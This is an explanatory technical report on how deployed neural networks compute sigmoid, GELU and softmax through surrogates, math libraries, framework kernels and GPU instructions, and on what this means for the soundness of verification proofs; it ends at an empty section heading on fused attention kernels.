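# How deployed neural networks approximate sigmoid, GELU and softmax, and what verification claims about them cover

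## The smooth function, its surrogate and the function that runs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function. Without activation functions, the whole chain would reduce to a single matrix multiplication and addition. In neural network verification, researchers try to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some region, instead of testing it on samples. Such a proof is about a mathematical function, but an activation function like the sigmoid usually exists in several versions by the time anyone proves something about it.

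For a neuron with weighted sum z and a sigmoid activation, the paper describing the network defines the output as s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The verifier uses a simpler, piecewise linear function p(z), which is 0 for z below −2, 1/2 + z/4 for z from −2 to 2, and 1 for z above 2. The chip has only 8 bits for the output, so it returns e(z), which is at best the available multiple of 1/256 nearest to s(z).

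Suppose the verifier uses p to prove that the output is at least 0.731 whenever z is at least 1. This is true for p, since p(1) = 0.75, and narrowly true for s, since s(1) is about 0.73106. It is false on the chip, because e(1) = 187/256, or about 0.73047. Now suppose the property is that the output is at least 0.953 whenever z is at least 3. At z = 3, p returns 1 and the chip returns 244/256, or about 0.95313, so both satisfy it, but s(3) is about 0.95257 and does not. These thresholds are deliberately set between the curves, and a threshold of 0.5 would hold for all three functions. Still, the examples raise the general question of whether a property proved with p also holds for s or e.

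In this report, the smooth network is the network as written in mathematics, with exact activations s over the real numbers. The function p is a surrogate that replaces s so that an exact verifier can handle the network. The function e is the executed approximation of s, including rounding and edge cases. The deployed network consists of the executed approximations, the number formats, the order of operations and the hardware.

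### Sigmoid, GELU and softmax

The sigmoid is the simplest of the three smooth activations. It never decreases, it is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and it satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z). The surrogate above is the sigmoid's tangent at zero, clipped to [0, 1].

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They start from a neuron that multiplies its input x at random by one or zero, with probability Φ(x) of a one, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average result is the activation:

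GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), with Φ(x) = ½(1 + erf(x/√2)),

where erf is the error function. Unlike the sigmoid, GELU is not monotonic. For negative x it dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then creeps back towards zero. The same paper offers two cheaper formulas, 0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)]) and x·s(1.702x), with s the sigmoid. At x = 1 the exact definition gives 0.8413, the tanh formula 0.8412 and the sigmoid formula 0.8458. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the tanh formula in every experiment they report, so the function they defined and the function they ran differed from the start. From here on, GELU without qualification means x·Φ(x).

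Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, classes it as a global activation, because each output depends on every input. In the form that practical software favours, its j-th output is

exp(x_j − a) / Σ_i exp(x_i − a), with a = max_i x_i.

Subtracting the maximum score a from every score leaves softmax mathematically unchanged, because the factor exp(−a) cancels, but it prevents overflow on a computer. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, calculate that exp(x) exceeds the largest finite number in the 16-bit floating-point format when x passes about 11.0, and in the 32-bit format when x passes about 88.7. For example, if the scores are 12 and 10, exp(12) is about 162,755, but the 16-bit maximum is about 65,500. Without the subtraction, the 16-bit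 computation ends in infinity divided by infinity, which gives "not a number". With it, the exponentials are 1 and 0.135 and the outputs are 0.881 and 0.119. Two formulas for the same s can therefore lead to very different e.

### Why exact verifiers replace the curve

The oldest exact verification methods were built around ReLU, the activation max(x, 0), which has two straight pieces. One of these methods translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A binary variable records which piece of the ReLU is in use, and everything else is linear. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) states that every layer must be piecewise linear. A sigmoid does not meet this condition because it has no straight pieces for a binary variable to select.

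*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm able to settle every verification question for networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh exists if and only if some algorithm can decide all first-order statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The question of whether the second algorithm exists goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, and Bollig's lecture notes of April 2026 still treat it as unresolved. Nobody can therefore currently promise a verifier for s that always terminates with the right answer, as one can for piecewise-linear networks, though it may still be possible to prove particular properties of particular sigmoid networks.

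Replacing s by p gets around both difficulties, at a price in size. *Verisig* (2018), a verification tool for systems with neural network controllers, was compared by its developers with a mixed-integer encoding that used roughly 100 linear pieces per sigmoid, and so about 100 binary variables per neuron. Once the pieces are chosen, the rest is routine. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, show that any continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable is a weighted sum of ReLUs plus a constant. The surrogate from the opening example is

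p(z) = ¼·ReLU(z + 2) − ¼·ReLU(z − 2),

and any tool that accepts ReLU networks can take it from there.

Such a proof also covers s if it allows for the distance between s and this p, which is largest at z = 2 and z = −2, where it is about 0.1192. Schwartz and colleagues attach an unknown error of bounded size to each neuron and require the property to hold for every value the error could take. If the bound is at least this large, the true sigmoid is among the functions covered. Without the error term, the result applies only to p. The bound must also be correct. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction for what the activation may do between the points at which they sample it, but in their experiments they sampled 1,000 points and left the correction out, having found it negligible in the cases they checked by hand. The omission is probably harmless in practice, but it leaves the bound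 not strictly proved.

Another family of verifiers computes straight lines above and below s during the analysis instead of using a surrogate. These methods also analyze s rather than e, the function the chip runs.

### Rounding, order and quantization

The chip cannot run s exactly because it computes with floating-point numbers, each of which is a whole number with a limited count of bits, multiplied by a power of two. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at a given size is one unit in the last place, or ulp. The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant bits (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*), so its ulp is about 0.00000012 between 1 and 2. The gap doubles at each power of two and reaches 2 at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, where rounding to the nearest number can introduce an error of up to half an ulp, or 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász,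 Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this to show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding also makes floating-point addition non-associative, so the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A layer may sum thousands of products, and parallel hardware may group them differently from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore treat a deployed network as returning a set of possible outputs for each input.

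Errors of this size can change a function's shape as well as its values. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) examines SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at an x about 0.000003 larger. The drop is tiny, but a verifier that bounds the function on an interval by evaluating only the two endpoints relies on the function never decreasing.

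Quantization is much coarser. It stores each value as a small whole number, a code q, and two constants convert codes back into real values:

real value = scale × (q − zero point).

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for makers of hardware that runs networks on small devices, fixes the sigmoid's output at scale 1/256 and zero point −128. Code 59 therefore stands for (59 + 128)/256 = 187/256, the chip's output at z = 1 in the opening example. Codes run from −128 to 127, so the largest output is 255/256 and the sigmoid never returns 1, however large z becomes. Between 1/2 and 1, its steps are 65,536 times as wide as those of the 32-bit floating-point format. This output format does not completely determine e. Google says that hardware may deviate slightly from bit-exact results and offers no hard guarantees, so two chips that follow the specification may run different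 functions.

### Soundness, completeness and margin

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Suppose a network's smallest output over some region is 0.3 and the property asks for a positive output. A verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.1 proves the property. A cruder verifier might compute −0.1 and have to answer "unknown", which makes it incomplete but still sound. A verifier that claimed a lower bound of 0.4 would be unsound. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. As Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, even though its answer is not a proof.

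Both notions are relative to a model of the network. A verifier may be sound for the smooth network and still certify properties that fail on the deployed one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient techniques for finding such failures in two verifiers.

Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that every input within distance ε of a given input x receives the same class as x. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states this property in terms of the margin, the score of the winning class minus the score of a competitor. If a network scores an image 2.0 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", the margin is 0.6. The image is robust when the margin over every competitor stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε around it. If a verifier shows that the margin never drops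 below 0.25 in that ball, it has proved robustness with 0.25 to spare. This spare amount makes it possible to carry a proof from one network to another.

### The transfer argument

Write N_p(x) for the quantity that must stay positive, computed with the surrogate, and N_t(x) for the same quantity computed with some target function t. The transfer argument takes one line:

if |N_p(x) − N_t(x)| ≤ δ and N_p(x) ≥ m > δ for every x in the region, then N_t(x) ≥ m − δ > 0.

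A property proved with a margin above δ survives any change that moves the checked quantity by at most δ. (If δ bounds each class score separately, the difference of two scores can move by 2δ, and the margin must exceed that.)

The result now depends on δ, the distance between two particular functions. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) computes it for a toy ReLU network with a single hidden layer and its 4-bit quantized counterpart. Over a small region of inputs, the outputs differ by at most 0.067, or 0.044 if only the weights are quantized and the activations stay in floating point. Any proof about the original network is the same in both cases, but the margin it needs is about 50% larger when the activations are quantized too.

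The opening neuron shows the same dependence for a smooth activation. The largest distance between p and s is 0.1192, and between p and e it is 31/256, or about 0.1211. A property proved with p at a margin of 0.12 therefore transfers to the ideal sigmoid but, by this argument, not to the chip. The property may still hold on the chip, but the proof doesn't establish it. Going from p to e by way of s gives a looser bound, because the two distances are added. The distance from s to e can approach 1/256, or about 0.0039, when s is near 1 and above the largest output code, which brings the total to 0.1231.

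A verifier cannot determine the right δ from the network it is given, as Murray's experiments show. Murray took a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits, added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this has only a small effect on which ReLUs are active. In 32-bit arithmetic, it makes rounding errors about six orders of magnitude larger. Accuracy barely moved, from 98.40% to 98.33%. A formally verified certifier, which works in real arithmetic and so cannot distinguish the two networks, still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of those, a search found a nearby image that the running network classifies differently. The same search at the same distance found none on the unmodified network.

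Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics yet, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard for writing the properties to be verified. A node labelled "Sigmoid" identifies the mathematical function without specifying the arithmetic used to compute it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between the verified model and the original program the implementation gap, and finds that most verification papers rely on the unstated assumption that their guarantees also hold for the program.

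Murray addresses this by requiring extra margin, equal to a proved bound on how much floating-point outputs can differ from those computed in real arithmetic anywhere in the ball. The theory behind that bound covers only activations that floating-point hardware evaluates without rounding. This includes ReLU, which returns either its input or zero, but excludes sigmoid and tanh. A bound for those two has to start with the code that computes the exponential function.

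## How math libraries and frameworks compute sigmoid, GELU and softmax

Most processors add, multiply and divide floating-point numbers in hardware but leave the exponential function to software. In C, the math.h library provides it, and the common activations need only a few of the library's functions. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023), a collection of neural network code for testing verification tools, lists seven: the exponential, expm1 (which returns exp(x) − 1), log1p (the logarithm of 1 + x), tanh, the error function, the absolute value and the maximum. The exponential matters most here because sigmoid and softmax call it directly, and library code for tanh and the error function often uses it too.

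### Computing one exponential

A polynomial can follow exp(x) closely on a short interval, but a 32-bit exponential has to cover inputs from about −104 to 88. The code therefore starts with range reduction. It takes k, the whole number nearest to x/ln 2, and computes the remainder r = x − k·ln 2. Then

exp(x) = 2ᵏ · exp(r), with |r| ≤ ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.3466.

A polynomial approximates exp(r). Multiplying by 2ᵏ takes very little computation, because floating-point formats store the exponent in a separate field and the code only has to add k to that field.

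For x = 1.5, x/ln 2 is about 2.164, so k = 2 and r = 1.5 − 1.386294 = 0.113706. The simplest polynomial is the start of the Taylor series, 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6. Written as 1 + r(1 + r(1/2 + r/6)), it takes three multiplications and three additions, and it gives 1.1204151. Multiplying by 2² gives 4.4816606. The true value is 4.4816891, so the result is too low by 0.0000285. Between 4 and 8, the ulp of a 32-bit number is about 0.00000048, so the error is about 60 ulp.

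Range reduction can also introduce errors. For x = 80, k is 115. If the code stored ln 2 as a single 32-bit number, it would have to round 115·ln 2, making r about 0.0000036 too small and the final result about 40 ulp too low. rten_vecmath's *exp.rs*, an open-source exponential that handles several inputs at once, avoids this by splitting ln 2 into 0.693145752 and 0.00000142860677. The larger part has only 15 significant bits, so its product with any k that can occur fits into the 24 available bits without rounding. The code subtracts the larger product first and then the smaller one, a method known as Cody–Waite reduction.

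The same file uses the constant 12,582,912 (1.5 × 2²³) to find k. Floating-point numbers of this size are 1 apart, so adding the constant to x/ln 2 rounds the sum to a whole number. Subtracting the constant then leaves k.

### From 60 ulp to half an ulp

Extending the Taylor polynomial to degree 5 reduces its error at x = 1.5 to less than 0.03 ulp. But the polynomial is most accurate at r = 0 and gets worse towards the ends of the interval, so at r = −0.3466 it is still off by about 38 ulp.

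Library authors therefore use minimax polynomials, whose coefficients make the largest error on the whole interval as small as possible. These coefficients differ only slightly from Taylor's, and a comment in rten_vecmath describes its own as very close but not identical. For the exponential, however, this small adjustment divides the largest error by roughly 2ⁿ at degree n. At degree 5, the factor is about 32, which reduces the error from 38 ulp to a little over 1. At degree 6, the minimax polynomial's largest error is about 0.03 ulp.

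Beyond that point, the error comes mainly from rounding rather than the polynomial. Each 32-bit operation can add a rounding error of up to half an ulp of its result, and these errors can accumulate. The usual remedy is to do the intermediate steps in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits only at the end. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) describes a library, Newlib, that contains both designs. Its default is older code with a largest error of 0.911 ulp for exp. A build option replaces this code with functions from the chip designer Arm that compute in 64 bits internally. Arm's own library, the GNU C Library and musl, a small C library for Linux, all have a largest error of 0.502 ulp for exp. The last two used to compute exp differently. The change log of musl, for example, records a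 new expf from around April 2019.

Some code splits the input more finely, into more than two parts. This leaves a smaller remainder, so the polynomial needs fewer terms. The LLVM compiler project's C library, for example, ends its 32-bit exponential by multiplying three factors, exp_hi · exp_mid · exp_lo, and converts the result to a 32-bit number only once (code review by library developer lntue, 2025).

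### Overflow, cancellation and clamping

With an accurate exponential in hand, tanh looks easy, since

tanh(x) = (exp(2x) − 1)/(exp(2x) + 1).

emmtrix's *tanh Software Implementation*, a page of measurements in 32-bit arithmetic, shows two places where this formula breaks down. Above x ≈ 44.4, exp(2x) overflows to infinity in both numerator and denominator, and the quotient is "not a number" (NaN). Near zero the trouble is cancellation, the loss of digits when a program subtracts nearly equal numbers. At x ≈ 0.00000003, exp(2x) rounds to exactly 1, the subtraction leaves 0, and the formula returns 0 although the right answer is almost exactly x.

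The function expm1 avoids this second problem by computing exp(x) − 1 without first forming exp(x), which preserves the small digits. With t = expm1(2x), the formula t/(t + 2) stays within about 2.5 ulp of tanh, although it too produces NaN above 44.4. An alternative, 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1), never produces NaN but again loses accuracy for small inputs. Since no single formula works everywhere, emmtrix recommends using a polynomial near zero, the expm1 formula in the middle, and ±1 for large inputs. Beyond |x| ≈ 8.32, the constant is within 2 ulp of the true value.

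The error function also needs different formulas for different input ranges. Sun Microsystems released the FDLIBM library in the 1990s, and many current libraries are derived from it. FDLIBM uses ratios of polynomials up to |x| = 1.25. Beyond that, it computes the small difference between the function's value and ±1 using an exponential of roughly −x², and from |x| = 6 it returns ±1.

Sigmoid behaves better than tanh if the code uses the right formula. In 1/(1 + exp(−x)), overflow in the exponential is harmless because 1 divided by infinity is 0 and the true value is below 10⁻³⁸. The equivalent formula exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) becomes infinity divided by infinity above x ≈ 88.7, unless the code first clamps x, replacing values beyond a limit with the limit itself. From x ≈ 16.64 upward, exp(−x) is too small to change the 1 it is added to, so the 32-bit sigmoid returns exactly 1. The ideal sigmoid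 and the 8-bit sigmoid on the chip in the opening example never reach 1.

GELU similarly loses accuracy for large negative inputs. Its definition contains 1 + erf(x/√2), and below x ≈ −5.5 a 32-bit error function returns exactly −1. This makes both the sum and the activation 0, whereas the true GELU(−6) is about −0.000000006.

An answer of 0 has a relative error of 100%, but the transfer argument depends only on the absolute distance δ, and an absolute error of 0.000000006 will hardly ever change whether a property holds. No finite δ covers a NaN, so a proof that carries a property from s to e has to rule out NaN separately, which requires checking the formula and the clamps in the code.

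### The same source code, different functions

The C standard leaves the accuracy of expf, tanhf and erff to whoever implements the library. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, recommends the best possible accuracy for such functions but requires it only for a few operations, such as the square root. The result is a wide spread. Gladman and colleagues compared 13 libraries, and for the 32-bit functions of one variable they tried every input, about 4.28 billion of them, so the errors they report are true maxima. The following are the largest errors, in ulp, for six libraries:

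| Library | exp | expm1 | tanh | erf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM 20.1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| GNU C Library 2.42 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Apple 15.3.2 | 0.514 | 0.687 | 0.817 | 0.501 |
| musl 1.2.5 | 0.502 | 0.813 | 2.19 | 0.968 |
| FreeBSD 14.3 | 0.911 | 0.813 | 2.19 | 0.890 |
| Microsoft 2022 | 0.501 | 3.02 | 1.27 | 3.99 |

The same C source code calling tanhf thus computes a slightly different function on a system with the GNU library than on one with musl.

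musl is a good example of a library whose errors are small but come without a guarantee. According to musl's *Mathematical Library*, much of its code comes from FDLIBM by way of FreeBSD, and its developers aim for errors below 1.5 ulp. The page says that most commonly used functions meet this goal and lists the notable exceptions. tanh is not on the list, yet its measured error of 2.19 ulp misses the goal. The identical figure for FreeBSD probably reflects the common ancestry. Anyone who took 1.5 ulp from the documentation as a bound for a proof would have used a false premise.

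Gladman and colleagues point out that the GNU and Intel libraries choose code at run time based on the processor, so a library's name and version don't fully determine which function runs. A few instructions for approximate reciprocals and inverse square roots also return different results on Intel and AMD hardware, so the same program file can behave differently on two machines.

### Correct rounding

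A function is correctly rounded if it always returns the exact real result rounded once to a floating-point number. With rounding to the nearest number, the error is at most 0.5 ulp.

Compared with an error of 0.502 ulp, correct rounding reduces the error negligibly, but it defines exactly one correct output for each input. All correctly rounded libraries therefore agree on every input, whatever algorithm and processor they use. According to LLVM's *math.h* status page, correct rounding automatically meets the project's requirement of consistent results across platforms. A verifier can also describe e(x) as the exact value, rounded, without reading the code. And since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, a correctly rounded exp or tanh never decreases as x grows, a property that floating-point activations often lose.

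Libraries took a long time to adopt correct rounding because some exact results lie extremely close to the midpoint between two floating-point numbers. Suppose a library computes values to within 0.002 ulp before the final rounding. If the exact result lies 0.001 ulp below a midpoint, the computed value may land above it, and the library then rounds up when it should round down. A correctly rounded function has to detect such cases and handle them with more precision. This is manageable in 32 bits, because a developer can find all the hard cases by trying every input. To allow for the extra work, LLVM's performance goals let the slowest case take 10 to 20 times as long as the average.

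The main source of such code is CORE-MATH, a collection of correctly rounded functions. Manino and colleagues contrast it with musl and note that CORE-MATH's algorithms are backed by formal verification. Its functions can also be faster than existing ones. Zanella Netto (2024), in *math: Use tanhf from CORE-MATH*, proposed replacing the GNU library's tanh with the CORE-MATH version, which took about 20% less time per call on an AMD desktop processor.

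This was a change of policy for the GNU C Library. Its manual for version 2.30 stated that, apart from a few functions such as the square root, the library did not aim for correct rounding. Zimmermann counted 21 correctly rounded 32-bit functions in the library by February 2025 (*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, 2025) and 31 by September. These included the error function and tanh but not the exponential, which sigmoid and softmax use, as its 0.502 in the table shows. LLVM's library correctly rounds the 32-bit versions of all four functions in the table, in each of the four standard rounding modes.

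The GNU C Library has since imported more functions from CORE-MATH, presumably the 64-bit versions. These include erf in version 2.43 and tanh in version 2.44, according to the release notes. Coopersmith (2026) forwarded the notes for 2.44 in July, in *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*. In August, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that more functions were correctly rounded in both the GNU and LLVM libraries. Intel now offers both a default log and a correctly rounded cr_log.

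A sigmoid can be rounded incorrectly even when its exponential is rounded correctly. At x = 17, exp(−17) is about 0.00000004, so in 32-bit arithmetic 1 + exp(−17) rounds to 1 and the computed sigmoid is 1. The 32-bit number nearest to the true value is 0.99999994. Computing 1/(1 + exp(−x)) involves three roundings, in the exponential, the addition and the division, and a bound on the activation has to account for all of them. Softmax involves many more because it computes an exponential for every score and then sums them.

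### What frameworks run instead

Much neural network software does not call the C library for its activations. Library functions usually take one number at a time, whereas a layer has thousands of values to process, and modern processors can apply the same operation to 4, 8 or 16 numbers at once. *Mugi* (Price, Vellaisamy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a hardware design for language models, puts a single software evaluation of such functions at tens or even hundreds of processor cycles. It also cites measurements in which softmax took more than 40% of a transformer's running time when the model did not store and reuse its earlier results. Frameworks therefore have their own vectorized routines, called kernels, and networks that run on them do not benefit from the gains in the GNU library.

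The sigmoid in tract, an open-source engine for running trained networks, contains no exponential. It approximates the whole sigmoid by a ratio of two polynomials. The kernel first clamps x to the range from −18.6 to 18.6 and computes x². It then evaluates

P = 0.2499999971 + 0.008163842030·x² + 0.00004811817576·x⁴ + …,
Q = 1 + 0.1159886749·x² + 0.001524872358·x⁴ + 0.000003922935744·x⁶,

where P continues up to x¹², and the sigmoid is x·P/Q + ½. The shape of the formula comes from the symmetry s(−x) = 1 − s(x). It makes s(x) − ½ an odd function, which is x times a function of x². The first coefficient of P is almost exactly 1/4, the slope of the sigmoid at zero.

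For x = 3, x² is 9, P is 0.327403 and Q is 2.170273. This gives 3P/Q + ½ = 0.452574 + ½ = 0.952574, which matches s(3) to six digits. The kernel uses only multiplications, additions and one division, with no branches or table lookups, so it runs equally well on many inputs at once.

The result loses relative accuracy when x is very negative. The quotient is then close to −½, where 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000003 apart. Adding ½ does not restore the lost precision, so outputs near zero also change in steps of about 0.00000003. At x = −12, where the true sigmoid is about 0.000006, one step is already about 0.5% of the value.

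Eigen, a C++ linear algebra library, also has a rational approximation of the sigmoid, and its developers changed it for this reason. Below x = −9, the revised code returns exp(x), which is nearly equal to the sigmoid there. The developers' stated aim is a relative accuracy of a few ulp where the function tends to zero. Far out in the tail, exp(x) achieves this, but just below −9 it exceeds the sigmoid by about 0.012%, or roughly 1,000 ulp, so the substitution as they describe it cannot be that accurate at the switching point. The absolute difference there is only 0.000000015. Another version of Eigen computes exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) with its own built-in exponential, and exhaustive testing found a largest error of 4.5 ulp. A verification claim about "the sigmoid in Eigen" would therefore have to give the version.

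For softmax, ONNX Runtime, an engine that runs networks in the ONNX format, has separate CPU kernels for the steps of the stable formula. One finds the maximum score, another computes the exponentials and their sum, and a third produces the outputs. On recent Arm processors, a newer version of ONNX Runtime computes the exponential using FEXPA, an instruction that reads fractional powers of two from a small table inside the processor. For inputs below −127·ln 2, or about −88.03, the table index would overlap the bits that hold the exponent and the result would be NaN, so the kernel clamps inputs below −88 to −88.

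Softmax subtracts the maximum first, so an input of −100 comes from a score 100 below the highest. Its exponential should be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the clamp raises it to about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, which makes no practical difference to the outputs. Without the clamp, a single NaN would enter the sum and make every output of the layer NaN.

### Three formulas for GELU

All the differences so far arise when software tries to compute the same mathematical function. With GELU, the function itself may differ, because networks use all three of Hendrycks and Gimpel's formulas under this name: the definition (the erf form), the approximation with tanh (the tanh form) and x·s(1.702x) (the sigmoid form). Their values in exact arithmetic, to five decimal places, are:

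| x | erf form | tanh form | sigmoid form |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.00405 | −0.00364 | −0.01807 |
| −2 | −0.04550 | −0.04540 | −0.06434 |
| −1 | −0.15866 | −0.15881 | −0.15420 |
| 1 | 0.84134 | 0.84119 | 0.84580 |
| 2 | 1.95450 | 1.95460 | 1.93566 |
| 3 | 2.99595 | 2.99636 | 2.98193 |

Each approximation differs from the definition by the same amount at x and −x, because for the definition and both approximations, the value at x minus the value at −x is exactly x. The largest difference from the definition is about 0.00047 for the tanh form, near |x| = 2.7, and about 0.0203 for the sigmoid form, near |x| = 2.27. The two approximations differ from each other by up to about 0.021.

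For outputs between 2 and 4, a 32-bit ulp is about 0.00000024, so these gaps are about 2,000 ulp for the tanh form and 85,000 ulp for the sigmoid form. The least accurate erf implementation in the table of libraries is off by 4 ulp. Moving a network from one operating system to another therefore changes its GELU far less than replacing the erf form with the tanh or sigmoid form.

The constants are also easy to miscopy. Price and colleagues print the tanh form twice, and the second version has 0.004715 in place of 0.044715. This is surely a misprint, but code that used it would return about 1.925 at x = 2 instead of 1.955. The output would still look like a GELU, but that error is about 60 times the largest gap between the correct tanh form and the definition.

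Frameworks partly record which form of GELU a network uses. In PyTorch, GELU takes an argument called approximate. Its default value, "none", selects the erf form, and "tanh" selects the tanh form. The Gelu operator in ONNX has an attribute with the same name, values and default. Neither offers the sigmoid form, often called QuickGELU, so programmers write it out by hand. In an ONNX file, it typically appears as a multiplication by 1.702, a sigmoid and another multiplication.

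A proof about one GELU formula may not hold for another. Suppose a verifier uses the erf form and shows that an activation is at least 1.95 whenever its input is at least 2. This also holds for the tanh form, but it fails for the sigmoid form, which returns 1.936 at x = 2. The proof could be repaired by allowing for a difference of 0.0203 at every GELU, but this would use up a good deal of margin in a deep network. It is better to give the verifier the formula that the network runs. All three formulas are smooth functions over the real numbers, and a verifier that can bound exp, tanh and erf can handle any of them. Then δ no longer includes the difference between formulas, only the error of the code that evaluates the chosen one, which is typically a few ulp where the output is not close to zero.

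## GPU instructions and fused softmax kernels

Large neural networks mostly run on GPUs, which have dedicated hardware for functions like the exponential. Each of a GPU's many multiprocessors has several kinds of arithmetic unit. Tensor cores multiply matrices. General-purpose units do ordinary floating-point arithmetic, including the fused multiply-add (FMA), which computes a·b + c with one rounding instead of two. A special function unit computes approximate reciprocals, square roots, sines, logarithms and powers of two, each with a single instruction. It has no instruction for exp(x), so GPU code that uses this unit computes 2^(x·log₂ e).

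### Approximate instructions and their errors

CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, offers many functions in two versions, such as expf and the faster __expf for the exponential. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of the CUDA programming guide, lists a maximum error of 2 ulp for expf and 2 + ⌊|1.173x|⌋ ulp for __expf, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The __expf bound grows with |x|, from 3 ulp at x = 1 to 95 ulp at x = 80, because __expf multiplies x by log₂ e in 32-bit arithmetic before using the hardware instruction, without the Cody–Waite reduction that keeps this step's rounding error small on CPUs.

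This growth in relative error barely affects a sigmoid. Where exp(−x) has a large relative error, the sigmoid is very close to 0 or 1, and the error in __expf never moves it by more than about 0.0000001. The network's code may not show which version runs, because the compiler flag --use_fast_math replaces expf with __expf throughout a program. The value of e therefore depends on the compiler settings.

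The tanh instruction, which NVIDIA introduced with its Turing GPUs, is much less accurate. The guide gives a largest relative error of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.00049, for __tanhf, the CUDA function based on this instruction. Juffa (2021), in *Hardware-accelerated tanh() on Turing*, measured the instruction over its entire input range and found a largest relative error of about 0.0000111, or 134 ulp. The documented figure is 44 times as large.

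A program can compute the sigmoid as ½ + ½·tanh(x/2), which halves the absolute error of tanh. The sigmoid's error is then up to 0.00024 based on the documented figure for tanh, but only up to 0.0000056 based on the measured one. A proof that relies on the documentation therefore has to reserve 44 times as much margin for this source of error.

Juffa also wrote a substitute for older GPUs, using the instructions for powers of two and reciprocals. With t = |x|, it computes q = 2^(−2t·log₂ e), which is exp(−2t), then computes (1 − q)/(1 + q) and restores the sign of x. Below t ≈ 0.005, where 1 − q would lose digits to cancellation, it returns x. Its largest relative error is about 0.0000093, slightly better than that of the tanh instruction. On a Turing card, it ran at 248 billion calls per second, against 440 billion for the tanh instruction and 195 billion for CUDA's accurate tanhf. Juffa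 put both methods into one function that selects between them by GPU generation, so the same call can give slightly different results on different cards.

The tanh instruction can also provide a fast approximation of the error function for GELU. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *A very fast low-precision implementation of erff() for compute capability >= 7.5*, computes erf(x) as roughly tanh(1.12876x + 0.10065x³) and reports a maximum relative error of 0.00039. The tanh form of GELU in effect replaces erf(x) with nearly the same expression, tanh(1.12838x + 0.10091x³). A network that specifies the erf form but runs the forum code therefore computes something close to the tanh form. At x = 2.7, the result differs from the true GELU by about 0.00045, which is close to the tanh form's maximum error.

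### Published errors as premises of a proof

NVIDIA derived the error figures for these functions from "extensive, though not exhaustive, testing" and does not guarantee them. At least one earlier figure was too low. A forum post, *Larger than expected / documented error in erfcinvf()*, reports an error of 4 ulp in CUDA 8.0 for the inverse of the complementary error function. The guide listed 2 ulp at the time and now lists 4.

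A proof that takes δ from such a table shows that the property holds on the GPU provided that no untested input has a larger error. NVIDIA counts ulps from the correctly rounded result, whereas Gladman and colleagues counted from the exact result in their comparison of CPU libraries. An error of 2 ulp in NVIDIA's table can therefore be up to 2.5 ulp from the exact result. AMD's *HIP math API* lists a test range for each function and the ulp difference at the input with the largest absolute error, so another input in the range may have a larger ulp difference.

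Testing every input, as Gladman and colleagues did, can replace the assumption for a 32-bit function of one variable. A single card could run the tanh instruction on all 2³² inputs in about a hundredth of a second at the speed Juffa measured, though computing accurate reference values would take longer. The resulting bound would be certain for the GPU tested, but NVIDIA warns that results may differ between GPU architectures.

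A verifier could also model the hardware exactly. *PTX Math*, an open-source library, reproduces several of NVIDIA's approximate instructions bit for bit in software, including the one for 2ˣ but not the one for tanh. Its models differ by architecture. A verifier that used such a model would need no error bound for the instruction, because it would analyze e directly.

### Softmax in a fused attention kernel

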